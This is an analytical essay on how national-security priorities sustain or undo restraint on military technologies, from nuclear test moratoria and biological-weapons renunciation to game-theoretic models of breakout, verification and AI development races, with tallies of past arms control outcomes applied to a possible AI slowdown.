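# National security and the durability of restraint on military technologies, from nuclear testing to AI

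## What technological restraint is and how security priority can undo it

Technological restraint is a decision or agreement not to develop, test, hold or use a technology that the actor could pursue. States have practiced it with weapons since the ancient prohibitions on poison, and people now ask whether they could do the same with advanced AI, which some want governments and companies to slow down or stop. Most of the scholarship concerns arms control. In *Enemies in Agreement*, the political scientist Jane Vaynman uses Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's 1961 definition of arms control as any military cooperation between potential enemies that aims to make war less likely, less violent or less costly to prepare for. Restraint is broader, because a state can also hold back on its own.

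During the Cold War, the United States abandoned one restraint on weapons and kept another, which is puzzling because it faced the same rival both times. In November 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain suspended nuclear tests. In September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing and, as Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* recounts, the United States followed two weeks later. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons, and that decision lasted.

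### What a restraint covers, and when it has broken

A moratorium is a suspension declared for a set time or until further notice, usually without a treaty or inspection. A renunciation is a decision to give up a whole class of weapon with no planned return. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas reserves "restraint" for something close to a renunciation, a decision to refrain indefinitely from developing, or at least deploying, a technology. A wider definition that includes moratoria is more useful for history because it lets historians compare pauses with permanent bans.

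Restraints also differ in the stage of a weapon's life that they limit. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes several kinds. The nuclear nonproliferation treaty tries to keep states from acquiring the underlying technology. The bans on land mines and cluster munitions forbid states to develop, produce or stockpile the weapons but don't restrict the underlying technology. Other treaties cap numbers or regulate only use in war. Restraints can also limit testing, as the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 did by banning tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. A single decision can treat the stages differently. Nixon's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, now among the State Department's records, renounced the use of biological weapons but kept research for defensive purposes. The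 stage affects how quickly a state can reverse a restraint, because a state that has closed its weapons factories has to rebuild them, while one that has only promised not to use its arsenal can break the promise in a day.

The State Department's historians call Nixon's decision unilateral. Mutual restraint is usually written down, but it need not be. CNAS gives as an example the American and Soviet choice to refrain from pursuing anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs, although the example is imperfect because both countries had tested anti-satellite weapons by the mid-1980s. After reviewing cases from antiquity onward, CNAS concluded that legal status has little or no bearing on whether restraint succeeds, even though one would expect a legally binding treaty to outlast a moratorium. States bombed undefended cities in the Second World War in violation of binding treaties, but they have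 complied with the Australia Group, an informal arrangement of 1985 that restricts exports useful for making chemical and biological weapons.

Breakout means leaving a restraint, openly or secretly, to gain an advantage before others can respond. The United States openly withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, notes that Russia openly suspended its part in the transparency process of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, in 2023. Other states can see open steps like these and adjust. Secret violation is worse for them because they keep limiting themselves after the benefit has gone. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, an essay in the Texas National Security Review, says that Germany and Japan secretly violated the naval limits of the interwar years.

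CNAS calls arms control successful when it restrains what states actually do, and treats success as a matter of degree because few agreements are free of violations. Judging whether restraint has held therefore means asking who held back, from what, and for how long. The prohibition on poison gas has held in most states' wars, yet Bashar al-Assad used gas against his own people in Syria. Germany used gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against a power that could reply in kind, so its restraint extended only to some of its enemies. Restraint is also easy to overlook when a technology was never built. Maas points out in a Verfassungsblog essay that people looking back tend to assume an abandoned technology would never have worked, and so miss cases in which a government could have gone ahead and chose not to.

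### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gave the standard account of why states content with the status quo still arm against each other. Many of the ways a state makes itself safer make other states less safe. Britain, for instance, needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy of that size could also raid any coast and cut off any country's trade. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, objected that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain any closer to Berlin. Jervis thinks Grey was half right. The German fleet was an instrument against Britain, but German colonies and trade were already vulnerable to the British navy, whether Britain intended that or not.

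The severity of the dilemma depends mostly on what a state stands to lose if it holds back and its rival does not. A state that could survive being cheated can wait and see. Jervis adds that leaders act on how vulnerable they feel, which may differ from how vulnerable they are, and that states which value security above all else respond to even minimal threats and demand high levels of arms. Two governments can thus face the same rival and the same weapon and reach opposite conclusions about whether restraint is safe.

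A technology's civilian uses further complicate restraint. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology is dual-use to some degree, meaning it has both civilian and military applications, and that states want to curb military competition without giving up the civilian benefits.

### How security priority undoes restraint

Security framing means presenting a technology mainly as a way to beat a rival state or avoid losing to one. It can weaken a restraint in at least four ways, which tend to reinforce one another.

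Security priority undoes restraint most directly by raising the expected gain from having the technology. Military value is what a technology adds to a state's ability to deter, fight or coerce, compared with the alternatives it already has. In the American debate over a crash program for the hydrogen bomb, known as the "super", opponents thought the country's margin of safety was large enough to survive a Soviet lead. Advocates, whom Jervis quotes, held that if the Russians got it first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". The two sides disagreed about how much the country would lose by coming second, and the size of that loss determines how likely a rival's lead must be to justify a program. Suppose a program costs 1 unit and would prevent the loss from coming second. If that loss is 2 units, the program is worthwhile only when the chance of the rival getting there first is above 50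 percent. If the loss is 100 units, the chance need only be above 1 percent. A government that describes the loss as catastrophic therefore needs little intelligence about the rival to justify the program.

Security framing also moves decisions into secret bodies. Coe and Vaynman (2019) note in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states routinely conceal the details and even the overall extent of their arming. People who might argue for restraint can't do so if they don't know a program exists. Atomic Archive credits public concern about radioactive fallout with forcing the negotiations that led to the 1963 treaty, but when a program is classified, the public knows of much less to be concerned about. It is hard to say how often secrecy has changed an outcome, partly because the relevant records stay closed for decades. Secrecy also doesn't always work against restraint, since Nixon's renunciation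 came out of a debate inside his own administration.

Commercial interests, government institutions and legal powers can also weaken restraint. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control*, some critics claim that arms manufacturers lobby for confrontational policies because these justify buying more weapons, while others reply that the arms industry grows in response to political conflicts that exist anyway. Jervis argues more modestly that states satisfied with the status quo find it especially hard to cooperate once a military-industrial complex leads them to value arms for their own sake, which holds even if the industry doesn't cause the conflicts. CNAS notes that a weapon already in service may have advocates inside the bureaucracy. In 1961, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Department of Defense argued that the test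 moratorium jeopardized national security. Governments can also compel private companies. In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put defense orders ahead of a firm's other business, so a company's own decision to hold back may not be final.

Finally, security framing can make "the rival will do it anyway" a sufficient argument. Jervis found an unusually clear example in a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum compares three cases. If Britain alone builds, it gains a defensive advantage; if Russia alone builds, Russia gains an offensive one; if both build, the advantages cancel out and Britain has spent a good deal of money for no gain. The memorandum recommends building. It omits the case in which neither builds, although by its own reasoning this would leave Britain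 in the same strategic position as if both built, without the expense.

The argument assumes that a rival's conduct does not depend on one's own, which is sometimes true. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, claims that America's adversaries in general pursue their military programs with minimal regard for what the United States does or refrains from doing. In debates about AI, the same assumption leads to the argument that a developer who delays merely lets less scrupulous ones get ahead. But a rival that would ignore one-sided restraint might still accept mutual restraint. Finding out requires an attempt, and an official who assumes the rival will refuse has no reason to make one.

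### Security as a reason for restraint

Fear for national security has produced restraint as well as destroyed it. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that leaders turn to arms control when they come to see its absence as too dangerous, and that during the Cold War it took the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 to convince them. The wish to avoid a ruinously expensive naval race was a primary motive for the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. John F. Kennedy, who supported a test ban from 1956, also had a security reason. He believed a ban would keep other countries from obtaining nuclear weapons, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* records.

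Fear of reprisal can restrain states even during war. Germany withdrew its sawback bayonet in the First World War after reports that British and French troops would torture and kill soldiers found carrying one. CNAS argues that whether a state keeps to an agreement depends far more on this kind of reciprocity than on any legal penalty.

A state may even restrain itself to gain an advantage. *The Purposes of Arms Control* describes agreements that governments designed for this purpose, including the interwar limits by which the United States and Britain held Japan to six units of naval strength for every ten of theirs. A state that is confident in its other defenses may also lose little by giving up a weapon. Nixon (1969) told Americans that restricting the biological program to research would not leave them open to surprise by an enemy who ignored such restraints, and that the intelligence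 services would keep watching.

Whether a government speeds up or holds back seems to depend on what it fears. A government that mainly fears a rival having the technology will want to get it sooner. One that fears the race, or the technology in anyone's hands, has a reason to stop if the rival will stop too. In Jervis's terms, cooperation is most likely when being cheated would do a state little harm and a general breakdown of cooperation would do it great harm. Neither condition is easy to create deliberately. Weisiger doubts that near misses did much to make governments more willing to negotiate, including the 1983 Able Archer exercise, which he says was mistaken for the start of an attack. He also expects concern to fade the longer nuclear weapons go unused.

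### Why restraints hold or fail

One school holds that rivalry makes restraint nearly impossible. Dodge writes in the tradition of the strategist Colin Gray, who maintained that "arms control must fail" between politically hostile states because they want weapons for political ends and will ignore limits that get in the way. Her evidence includes Russia's violation and later suspension of New START, which has since expired. This is a serious case against trusting a rival to keep a treaty, but it proves less about whether restraint can last. Dodge complains that the United States has kept to the terms of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty since the 1990s, even though the Senate rejected it. Whether or not that was wise, the restraint has lasted for decades despite rivalry. CNAS also counts several successful treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union despite their hostility.

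Coe and Vaynman emphasize verification, which is how one party checks that another is keeping to a restraint. With good enough monitoring, a state need not trust its rival. The obstacle they identify is a monitoring trade-off, in which inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance may also reveal enough to endanger the inspected state.

CNAS considers military value the most important influence on whether states want a restraint, as do the legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof. States have mostly observed bans on weapons they could do without. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than chemical ones, but states have kept them because no other weapon does what they do. But military value cannot be the whole explanation. Gas forces enemy troops to fight in masks, which slows them and spoils their aim, and CNAS concedes that far more states would use it if only usefulness mattered.

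Norms and domestic politics may also contribute to restraint. Maas lists technologies that governments dropped because of bureaucratic infighting, public pressure or worry about their international standing, and argues that such cases are more common than people remember. Coe and Vaynman doubt that domestic politics is a separate cause. They argue that hawks can block an agreement only because states refuse the intrusive monitoring that would satisfy the hawks. Vaynman's book gives domestic politics a larger role, arguing that political upheaval in a rival state makes its intentions harder to read. A government that had been certain the rival would cheat may then risk an agreement, provided the inspections are strict. Maas is the most hopeful of these writers about restraint in general but is cautious about AI. In past cases of unilateral restraint, the technology often required long and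 uncertain development with no profitable uses along the way, was controlled by a single institution, or provoked public aversion. He finds these features weak or missing in AI.

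## Models of restraint between rivals

Two governments that have agreed to limit a weapon must decide every year whether to keep to the agreement. Game theorists, who study decisions whose results depend on what others decide, treat this as a repeated game, in which the same players face the same decision many times and can respond to each other's earlier choices. Even a very simple repeated game shows how tempting cheating can become before restraint breaks down, and how quickly each side needs to detect cheating.

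### Temptation, patience and detection

Let R be what each state gets in a period when both hold back, T what a state gets when it breaks out while its rival holds back, and P what each gets when they compete openly, with T > R > P. Let d, between 0 and 1, be the weight a state gives to the next period, so that at d = 0.9 a benefit next period counts for 90 percent as much as the same benefit now. Each state holds back until it discovers that the other has broken out, after which both compete openly for good. A breakout takes k periods to discover.

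A state that keeps the restraint receives R in every period, which is worth R/(1 − d) in total. A state that breaks out receives T for k periods and P ever after, which is worth [T(1 − d^k) + P·d^k]/(1 − d). Keeping the restraint is at least as good when

d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The numerator is what a state gains in each period of successful cheating, and the denominator is what it loses when the rival finds out and starts competing.

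If R = 3, P = 1 and T = 5, and a breakout is detected after one period, the fraction is 2/4. Restraint then lasts if both states give the next period at least half the weight of the present one, which is not very demanding. If the weapon is more useful, so that T is 9, the fraction rises to 6/8 and d must be at least 0.75. If that breakout also stays hidden for four periods, d must be at least about 0.93. The rival's response does as much harm as before, but it comes so late that only a very patient state is deterred. When d is 0.9, restraint can survive a detection delay of six periods if T is 5, but only two if T is 9.

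Suppose that breaking out leaves a lasting advantage, so that the state that did it gets 4 in every later period of open competition. It then gets more than 3 both while its cheating is secret and afterwards. The fraction is greater than 1, so no value of d is high enough to sustain restraint. Patience doesn't help, because the future is also better after a breakout, and neither does faster detection. Smaller lasting advantages also make restraint harder to sustain: with T = 5, raising P from 1 to 2.5 for the state that breaks out increases the required d from 0.5 to 0.8.

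Security framing matters most here, because an official who calls a technology decisive is in effect claiming that the first state to get it will be permanently better off than it would be under mutual restraint. A government that believes this has no reason to fear its rival's later retaliation.

Each state considers only whether it would benefit from cheating, so the condition doesn't include the harm to the state that is cheated. That harm matters once a state doubts that its rival is making the same calculation, which is the situation Jervis described.

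### The monitoring trade-off

The game above fixes the detection delay, whereas Coe and Vaynman let states choose to improve detection and ask why they so seldom do. In their model, a state that might arm bargains over a disputed issue with a state that might monitor it. In each period, the monitoring state either takes a costly step, such as going to war or arming in response, or offers a division of the issue. The other state decides whether to open itself to inspection and whether to accept the offer. If it accepts, it decides whether to invest in arming, which costs c and succeeds with probability p. Success becomes known at once, while the monitoring state detects a failed attempt with probability q, which is higher if there are inspections.

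Without a deal, the first state arms and stays closed, and the monitoring state either accepts this or responds by arming itself or going to war. The first state stays closed because openness would weaken it in a conflict, as Coe and Vaynman explain in their appendix. It is not trying to hide its program, since everyone in the model already knows that it will arm.

A deal would save both sides the cost of arming and fighting. Call the total saving S. The monitoring state can use part of it to reward the other for holding back, through better offers, and can withdraw the reward if it catches the other cheating. Call G the difference, for the state that might arm, between being newly armed and being caught and punished. A deal without inspections is then possible when

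d[p + q(1 − p)]S ≥ dpG − c

The right side is the expected gain from cheating minus the cost of cheating. The left side is the largest reward at stake multiplied by the chance that cheating is discovered, either because it succeeds or because the rival's intelligence services notice a failed attempt. Weapons that a state could build quickly, or that would greatly change the balance of power, require a higher q. A promise to stay at zero nuclear weapons therefore needs closer monitoring than a promise to stay at a hundred, because a few hidden weapons matter more when the rival has none.

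If spies and satellites can't provide a high enough q, the state can admit inspectors. The same condition then applies with the higher q, but the monitoring trade-off adds a second condition. What the inspectors learn must not make attacking or arming more attractive to the monitoring state than keeping the deal. The inspected state must therefore be open enough to prove compliance, but not so open that it puts itself at risk. If the minimum openness needed to prove compliance exceeds the maximum that is safe, no deal is possible.

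If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the model implies that a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. In the repeated game, a lasting advantage made restraint impossible because the reward for restraint, R, was fixed, whereas here the monitoring state can raise that reward by making concessions. Under perfect monitoring, a state that cheats gets only what it would have got with no deal, and both sides can share what they save by not racing. A rival that expects to gain permanently from a breakout might therefore still accept a restraint, but would probably want concessions in other disputes in return.

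Coe and Vaynman test the model on three periods. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, yet it obstructed inspections until the American invasion of 2003. The office that concealed the weapons programs also guarded Saddam Hussein, and he slept in palaces that were possible weapons sites. The CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams while the United States was supporting plots against him. On captured recordings, his officials discuss whether accepting an inspection request would endanger the regime. This is strong evidence that the trade-off was real to the Iraqis. The model fits the American side less well, because it assumes that both states fully understand the consequences of inspections, while most senior American officials took Iraq's refusals as a sign that it had something to hide. Misreading the other side's motives can apparently prevent a deal even where the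 trade-off alone might not.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could easily count, but reached no agreement on air and land forces. Britain refused the inspections that such an agreement would have required. Its Admiralty feared that inspections would reveal how low British stocks of war material had fallen, and so make France doubt that Britain could defend it against Germany as promised.

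In the first round of Cold War talks on intermediate-range missiles, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections of any missile facility at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided that they couldn't accept such inspections of their own plants either. In the second round, the Americans proposed inspecting only one production facility, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. The two governments signed a treaty in 1987. The rivals and the missiles were the same in both rounds, which makes it more plausible that the inspection terms mattered, although Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about how much their military had to hide.

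The three periods account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That shows the trade-off arose in important rivalries, but it doesn't show how often it was the deciding obstacle. Much of the record is also Western, since internal Soviet discussions are harder to obtain.

### When civilian and military uses overlap

Vaynman and Volpe ask which technologies make this trade-off worse. They look first at how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses. That depends on whether the two look different, follow different paths of development and appear in different places. It also depends on how fast an owner could convert one into the other. A battleship doesn't look like a freighter, but a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. An agreement needs more inspection when military and civilian uses are harder to tell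 apart.

They then consider integration, meaning how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Wider use makes each inspection more dangerous to the inspected state. Inspecting a drone factory may reveal commercial secrets and the weaknesses of many drones that the agreement doesn't cover, whereas inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

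| Telling military from civilian use | Extent of use | What states have agreed to | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Narrow | Limits with various kinds of monitoring | Long-range rockets since 1970 |
| Easy | Wide | Limits checked by each side's own intelligence or by restricted inspections | Warships, aircraft |
| Hard | Narrow | Limits with intrusive inspections | Nuclear and chemical technology |
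| Hard | Wide | Almost nothing | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006, satellites since 1970 |

Vaynman and Volpe call the combination in the last row a "dead zone". States need intrusive inspections to know whether anyone is cheating, but those inspections are also the riskiest to allow. In the talks on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, for example, the Soviet Union wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was civilian but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check, and three rounds of talks failed. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might reveal enough about American systems to create "an unacceptable risk".

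Their data cover 24 weapon technologies, some split by period, for a total of 29 cases. They judge that 23 strongly support their theory, one supports it moderately, five are neutral and none counts against it. But they coded the cases themselves, and some of the evidence is weaker than the rating suggests. For example, they count motor vehicles as strong support because no agreement limits them, although governments may never have much wanted one.

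The account also differs from Coe and Vaynman's on why talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, while the SALT talks succeeded in limiting them a few years later. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe point out that the Soviets had also moved their missiles into underground silos, where nobody could mistake them for space rockets on a launch pad. Both changes happened in the same years, so the case can't show which mattered more.

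Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone and expect efforts to control it to face insurmountable problems. Any sign of a military purpose would be deep in a system's code, which states would hesitate to show a rival because so many other military and commercial products would depend on it. Their argument is persuasive for an agreement that bans military AI and allows civilian AI.

The argument applies less clearly to a general slowdown. If two states limited all training of the most capable models, inspectors would only have to establish that nobody was training above the limit, without separating military from civilian uses. That might be easier if they could monitor large computing facilities without reading the code. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar possibility from the interwar years, when the powers could in principle have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, to make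 limits on mechanized armies easy to check. Such a ban would have sacrificed all the civilian value of the vehicles. A general AI slowdown would also sacrifice civilian benefits, though limiting the pace of development would give up less than a ban.

Vaynman and Volpe also tested their theory on a sample that excludes technologies that only improve other weapons, such as microprocessors and means of propulsion, partly because states gain little from mutual limits on them. They describe AI as an enabling technology for many other capabilities, so much of it would fall outside that sample. A technology's position can also change, as it did for rockets. They suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of what they possess, which avoids most inspections but allows a response only after the damage is done. In terms of the repeated game, responding that late is acceptable if a breakout brings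 a temporary gain but useless if the gain lasts.

### Races for a dangerous technology

The models so far concern weapons that threaten only the rival. Other models concern technologies that may also harm their makers, and these usually describe a single race with one winner. In a repeated game, the main support for restraint is the threat of later retaliation. A single race has no later periods in which the loser could retaliate, so only the fear of an accident holds a competitor back.

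Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0, whoever causes it. If another team wins safely, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for a team as a disaster.

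In equilibrium, when no team could do better by changing its own choice alone, the danger depends heavily on what the teams know. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all choose s = μ/(en), or full safety if that number exceeds 1. If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risks. If every team knows every team's capability, the leader needs only enough of a lead to make it pointless for the runner-up to reduce safety further, so a close race is dangerous.

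In the model from "Racing to the Precipice", two teams with full enmity and a maximum capability (μ) of 1.5 face a 25 percent chance of disaster when neither knows any team's capability, including its own. The risk is 50 percent when each knows only its own capability, and about 52 percent when each also knows the other's. If enmity falls to 0.5, the figures become 0, 33 and 30 percent. Ignorance is safest in both cases, but once teams know their own capability, learning their rival's raises the risk slightly at full enmity and lowers it slightly at 0.5. More teams usually increase the danger. With five teams at full enmity, the risk when no capabilities are known rises from 25 to 70 percent.

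Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the better performer always wins. In their model of two states, a lead raises the chance of winning by an amount that depends on how decisive the race is. A state that leads by half a unit wins about 62 percent of the time when decisiveness is 1 and more than 99 percent when it is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety raises the chance of winning by more.

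This also changes the effect of information. States that learn about each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or find that they are nearly level and cut safety sharply. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the calming effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive. They mention Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. Public knowledge of capabilities is therefore usually safer than private knowledge, which qualifies the earlier warning about too much information. However, inspectors who check whether a rival is keeping a limit may also learn how advanced it is. If the two sides turn out to be almost level in a race they both think decisive, that knowledge could weaken the restraint the inspections were meant to protect.

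Neither of these models lets a competitor stay out of the race. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) comes closer to restraint by letting states wait until they understand a technology better before using it. Whether the state that is behind will wait depends on how hostile the two are and how far behind it is. If hostility is moderate or the gap is wide, it doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. If hostility is high and the gap is small enough to leave it a chance, it cuts corners on safety, and the shared danger falls if it catches up. In the model, safety research that makes a risky technology somewhat safer can also tempt states to use it when they would otherwise have held back, which may cancel the benefit.

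A leading state might persuade a weaker competitor to give up one kind of technology by sharing other discoveries with it. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyzes such a pact. The pact needs no outside enforcer, because each side would lose by ending the exchange. When the rewards of being first are high, however, it works only if the gap between the two states is neither too small nor too large.

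More recent work has begun to test such races with human players. It builds on evolutionary models, in which strategies that do well spread through a population. In one of these, *To regulate or not* (2019), developers who act safely give up some of their payoff at each step, while those who ignore safety keep it and also move faster. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants responded to their opponent's last move and to their own position, and that those who were behind tended more toward the unsafe choice. This agrees with the prediction about hostile laggards, though the participants were playing a stylized game rather than making government decisions.

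*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a similar game to compare people with language models. Two companies choose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of the race ending after the fifth round and each later one. Unsafe development always earns a company more in that round, but each unsafe choice raises the chance that the company loses everything at the end. This loss falls on the company that took the risk, whereas a disaster in the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu harms everyone. Companies in the game therefore have a stronger selfish reason for caution, and its results may understate how readily rivals would gamble with a shared risk.

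### Assumed payoffs and single-minded states

Nobody has measured T, P or d for any real weapon, so the formulas can't be used to calculate how many years an AI slowdown would last. They do show the direction of an effect, such as slower detection making restraint harder, and that direction holds for a wide range of numbers. A historian can also explain almost any outcome afterwards by choosing suitable payoffs, so what officials wrote at the time, which Coe and Vaynman use, is better evidence than the fit between their model and the result.

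The models also treat each state as a single actor with one set of preferences, which leaves out disagreements within the state. In the missile talks of the 1980s, the Soviet military opposed inspections on security grounds, but the political leadership came to believe that the generals were mainly hiding waste and incompetence. The leadership's estimate of the danger prevailed, although Soviet secrets had changed little. With AI, the companies that build the systems have interests of their own, and a government may look ahead only as far as the next election.

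Beliefs about a decisive lead have the largest effect. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Vladimir Putin's 2017 statement that whoever leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world", and they build their model for prizes of roughly that kind. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) begins from the expectation that competition between the United States and China will intensify as artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people across most tasks, comes within reach. Governments have to act on a guess about how much a lead in AI would be worth. If it brings only a modest advantage for a year or two, the repeated game with P = 1 is the better guide, and quick detection could sustain a restraint. If it brings permanent dominance, a restraint cannot be sustained in that game, and only concessions or a shared fear of disaster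 could hold the parties back.

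## Counts of arms control attempts

Formal models show how restraint between rivals can fail. Scholars have counted cases to estimate how often it does. Their answers differ widely, mainly because some count the agreements that states have signed, while others list attempts at restraint and count how many worked.

### How rare agreements are

Coe and Vaynman call arms control "exceedingly rare", but they infer this from how much states arm rather than from a count of agreements. In 2016 the world spent about $2.7 trillion, or 2.2 percent of its output, on its armed forces, mostly without any agreed limit. Spending is only a rough guide to how common arms control is, because states can limit one weapon by treaty and spend the same money on another. Coe and Vaynman also note that most agreements date from the second half of the twentieth century. They suspect that satellites and electronic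 communications helped by giving states new ways to watch a rival from outside.

For her book, Vaynman counted written agreements in which actual or potential adversaries limit their arms or military activities. She found about 225 since 1713, or fewer than one a year, which makes them only somewhat more frequent than wars between states. The count includes terms that victors imposed on the defeated, such as the Treaty of Versailles, and agreements between states with fairly good relations. Two active rivals must therefore have freely chosen limits in fewer than 225 cases.

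In Vaynman's account, political upheaval in a rival can lead both trusting and suspicious states to sign agreements. A state that is 90 percent sure its rival would comply hardly needs a treaty. If a new leader, a cabinet reshuffle or public unrest in the other country lowers that confidence toward 50 percent, the state may hedge by putting an informal understanding in writing and adding light reporting requirements.

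Vaynman's opening example, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, involved two states that were suspicious of each other. That September, Ronald Reagan's advisers were arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers had been trying to interpret Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal and the Republican losses of 1986. The two states signed the treaty in December. Vaynman thinks these doubts probably helped bring it about, although the Soviet leadership had also come to see inspections as less dangerous, and one case can't separate the two causes. If she is right, a change of government can make a deal possible even when nobody knows whether the new leaders are more cooperative than the old ones.

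Governments have also considered agreements that they never signed. In *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements*, Kreps compiled a dataset of all the agreements proposed since 1945, with dates of signature and entry into force where applicable. Researchers can use such a dataset, unlike a list of treaties, to count the proposals that failed.

### How many attempts succeeded

The CNAS study, by Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth, includes a table of arms control attempts, from ancient Indian laws against poisoned arrows to the 2008 convention on cluster munitions. Each of its 44 rows pairs a weapon with the rule or rules meant to restrain it. The table describes each outcome in a few words and gives no totals.

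Counting the rows gives 14 plain successes and 15 qualified ones, such as "generally successful, with some exceptions". Another six attempts failed, three were short-lived and three collapsed after working for a time. The outcomes of the three ancient Indian laws are unknown. Of the 41 attempts with known outcomes, 34 percent succeeded if only plain successes count, and 71 percent if qualified ones count too. The higher rate rises to 76 percent if it also includes the treaties on missile defenses and intermediate-range missiles, which CNAS considers successful until the Cold War ended. Whether the table shows that restraint usually fails or usually works therefore depends on whether qualified successes are counted.

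The table puts five successive American–Russian agreements on strategic nuclear weapons in one row, and counting them separately would raise the strict rate to 40 percent. Some of the ratings are also debatable. The table rates the 1980 rules on incendiary weapons as "mixed success", but the study's text groups them with that year's land mine rules and calls the result "a miserable failure".

The differences between kinds of restraint are more informative than the overall rate, so the table below groups the 41 attempts by aim.

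| Aim of the restraint | Attempts | Plain successes | Qualified successes | Failed, short-lived or collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban use in war | 13 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Regulate how a weapon is used | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Ban deployment | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Ban making or owning a weapon | 9 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Limit numbers, deployment or ownership | 5 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Limit the spread of a technology | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
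| Restrict testing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Limits have the worst record among the larger groups. Four of the five applied to major weapons of rival great powers, and the only success was the series on strategic nuclear weapons that ended with New START. An agreement to slow AI would probably be a limit, since it would restrict how fast or how far states go without banning the technology. Five cases are too few for a reliable rate, but they are a reason not to apply the 71 percent figure to AI.

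### Desirability and feasibility

CNAS explains these outcomes with two groups of factors, desirability and feasibility. Desirability is the balance between a weapon's military value and its perceived horribleness, which includes cruel injuries, harm to civilians and the danger of upsetting the political or military order. Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether states can obey it and check on each other, and how many must take part. Earlier successes also help, as the 1997 land mine ban probably did for the ban on cluster munitions.

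The ban on blinding lasers scores well on both. It rules out weapons designed to blind permanently but allows lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily, so armies gave up little. Restraint can fail when a rule is hard to obey, as it did with submarines. Lamberth and Scharre recount in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that maritime law required a submarine to surface, give warning and take a merchant ship's crew aboard before sinking it. Germany tried to comply early in the First World War, but a surfaced submarine was vulnerable even to a lightly armed merchant ship. Accidents can also end restraint. Britain and Germany avoided bombing cities at the start of the Second World War, until German bombers went off course in August 1940 and hit central London.

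These factors are plausible, but the table can't confirm them. It has no column for military value, clarity or ease of verification, and someone who knows that states gave up a weapon could easily decide that it had little value. The table does include legal status. Among attempts with known outcomes, two of the six informal or tacit ones (33 percent) were plain successes, compared with 35 percent of the 34 legally binding ones. That fits the study's claim that legal status hardly matters, although informal restraints that failed are less likely to have left a record.

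### Keeping an agreement after signing it

A success rate counts several kinds of failure together. States never ratified the ban on submarines proposed in 1921–22, so it never took effect. They adopted the ban on bombing undefended cities but violated it in war. The treaty on missile defenses limited what both sides deployed until the United States withdrew from it.

Withdrawal can be very rare once states have joined a treaty. CNAS notes that North Korea is the only country to have left the nuclear nonproliferation treaty, and that nine countries have nuclear weapons when many had expected 25 to 30. By 2022 no member of the cluster munitions convention had used the weapons, but Russia, Syria and Saudi Arabia, which had not joined, had used them. Treaties like these have low violation rates partly because the states most likely to want the weapon stay out. India, Pakistan and Israel, for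 example, never signed the nonproliferation treaty.

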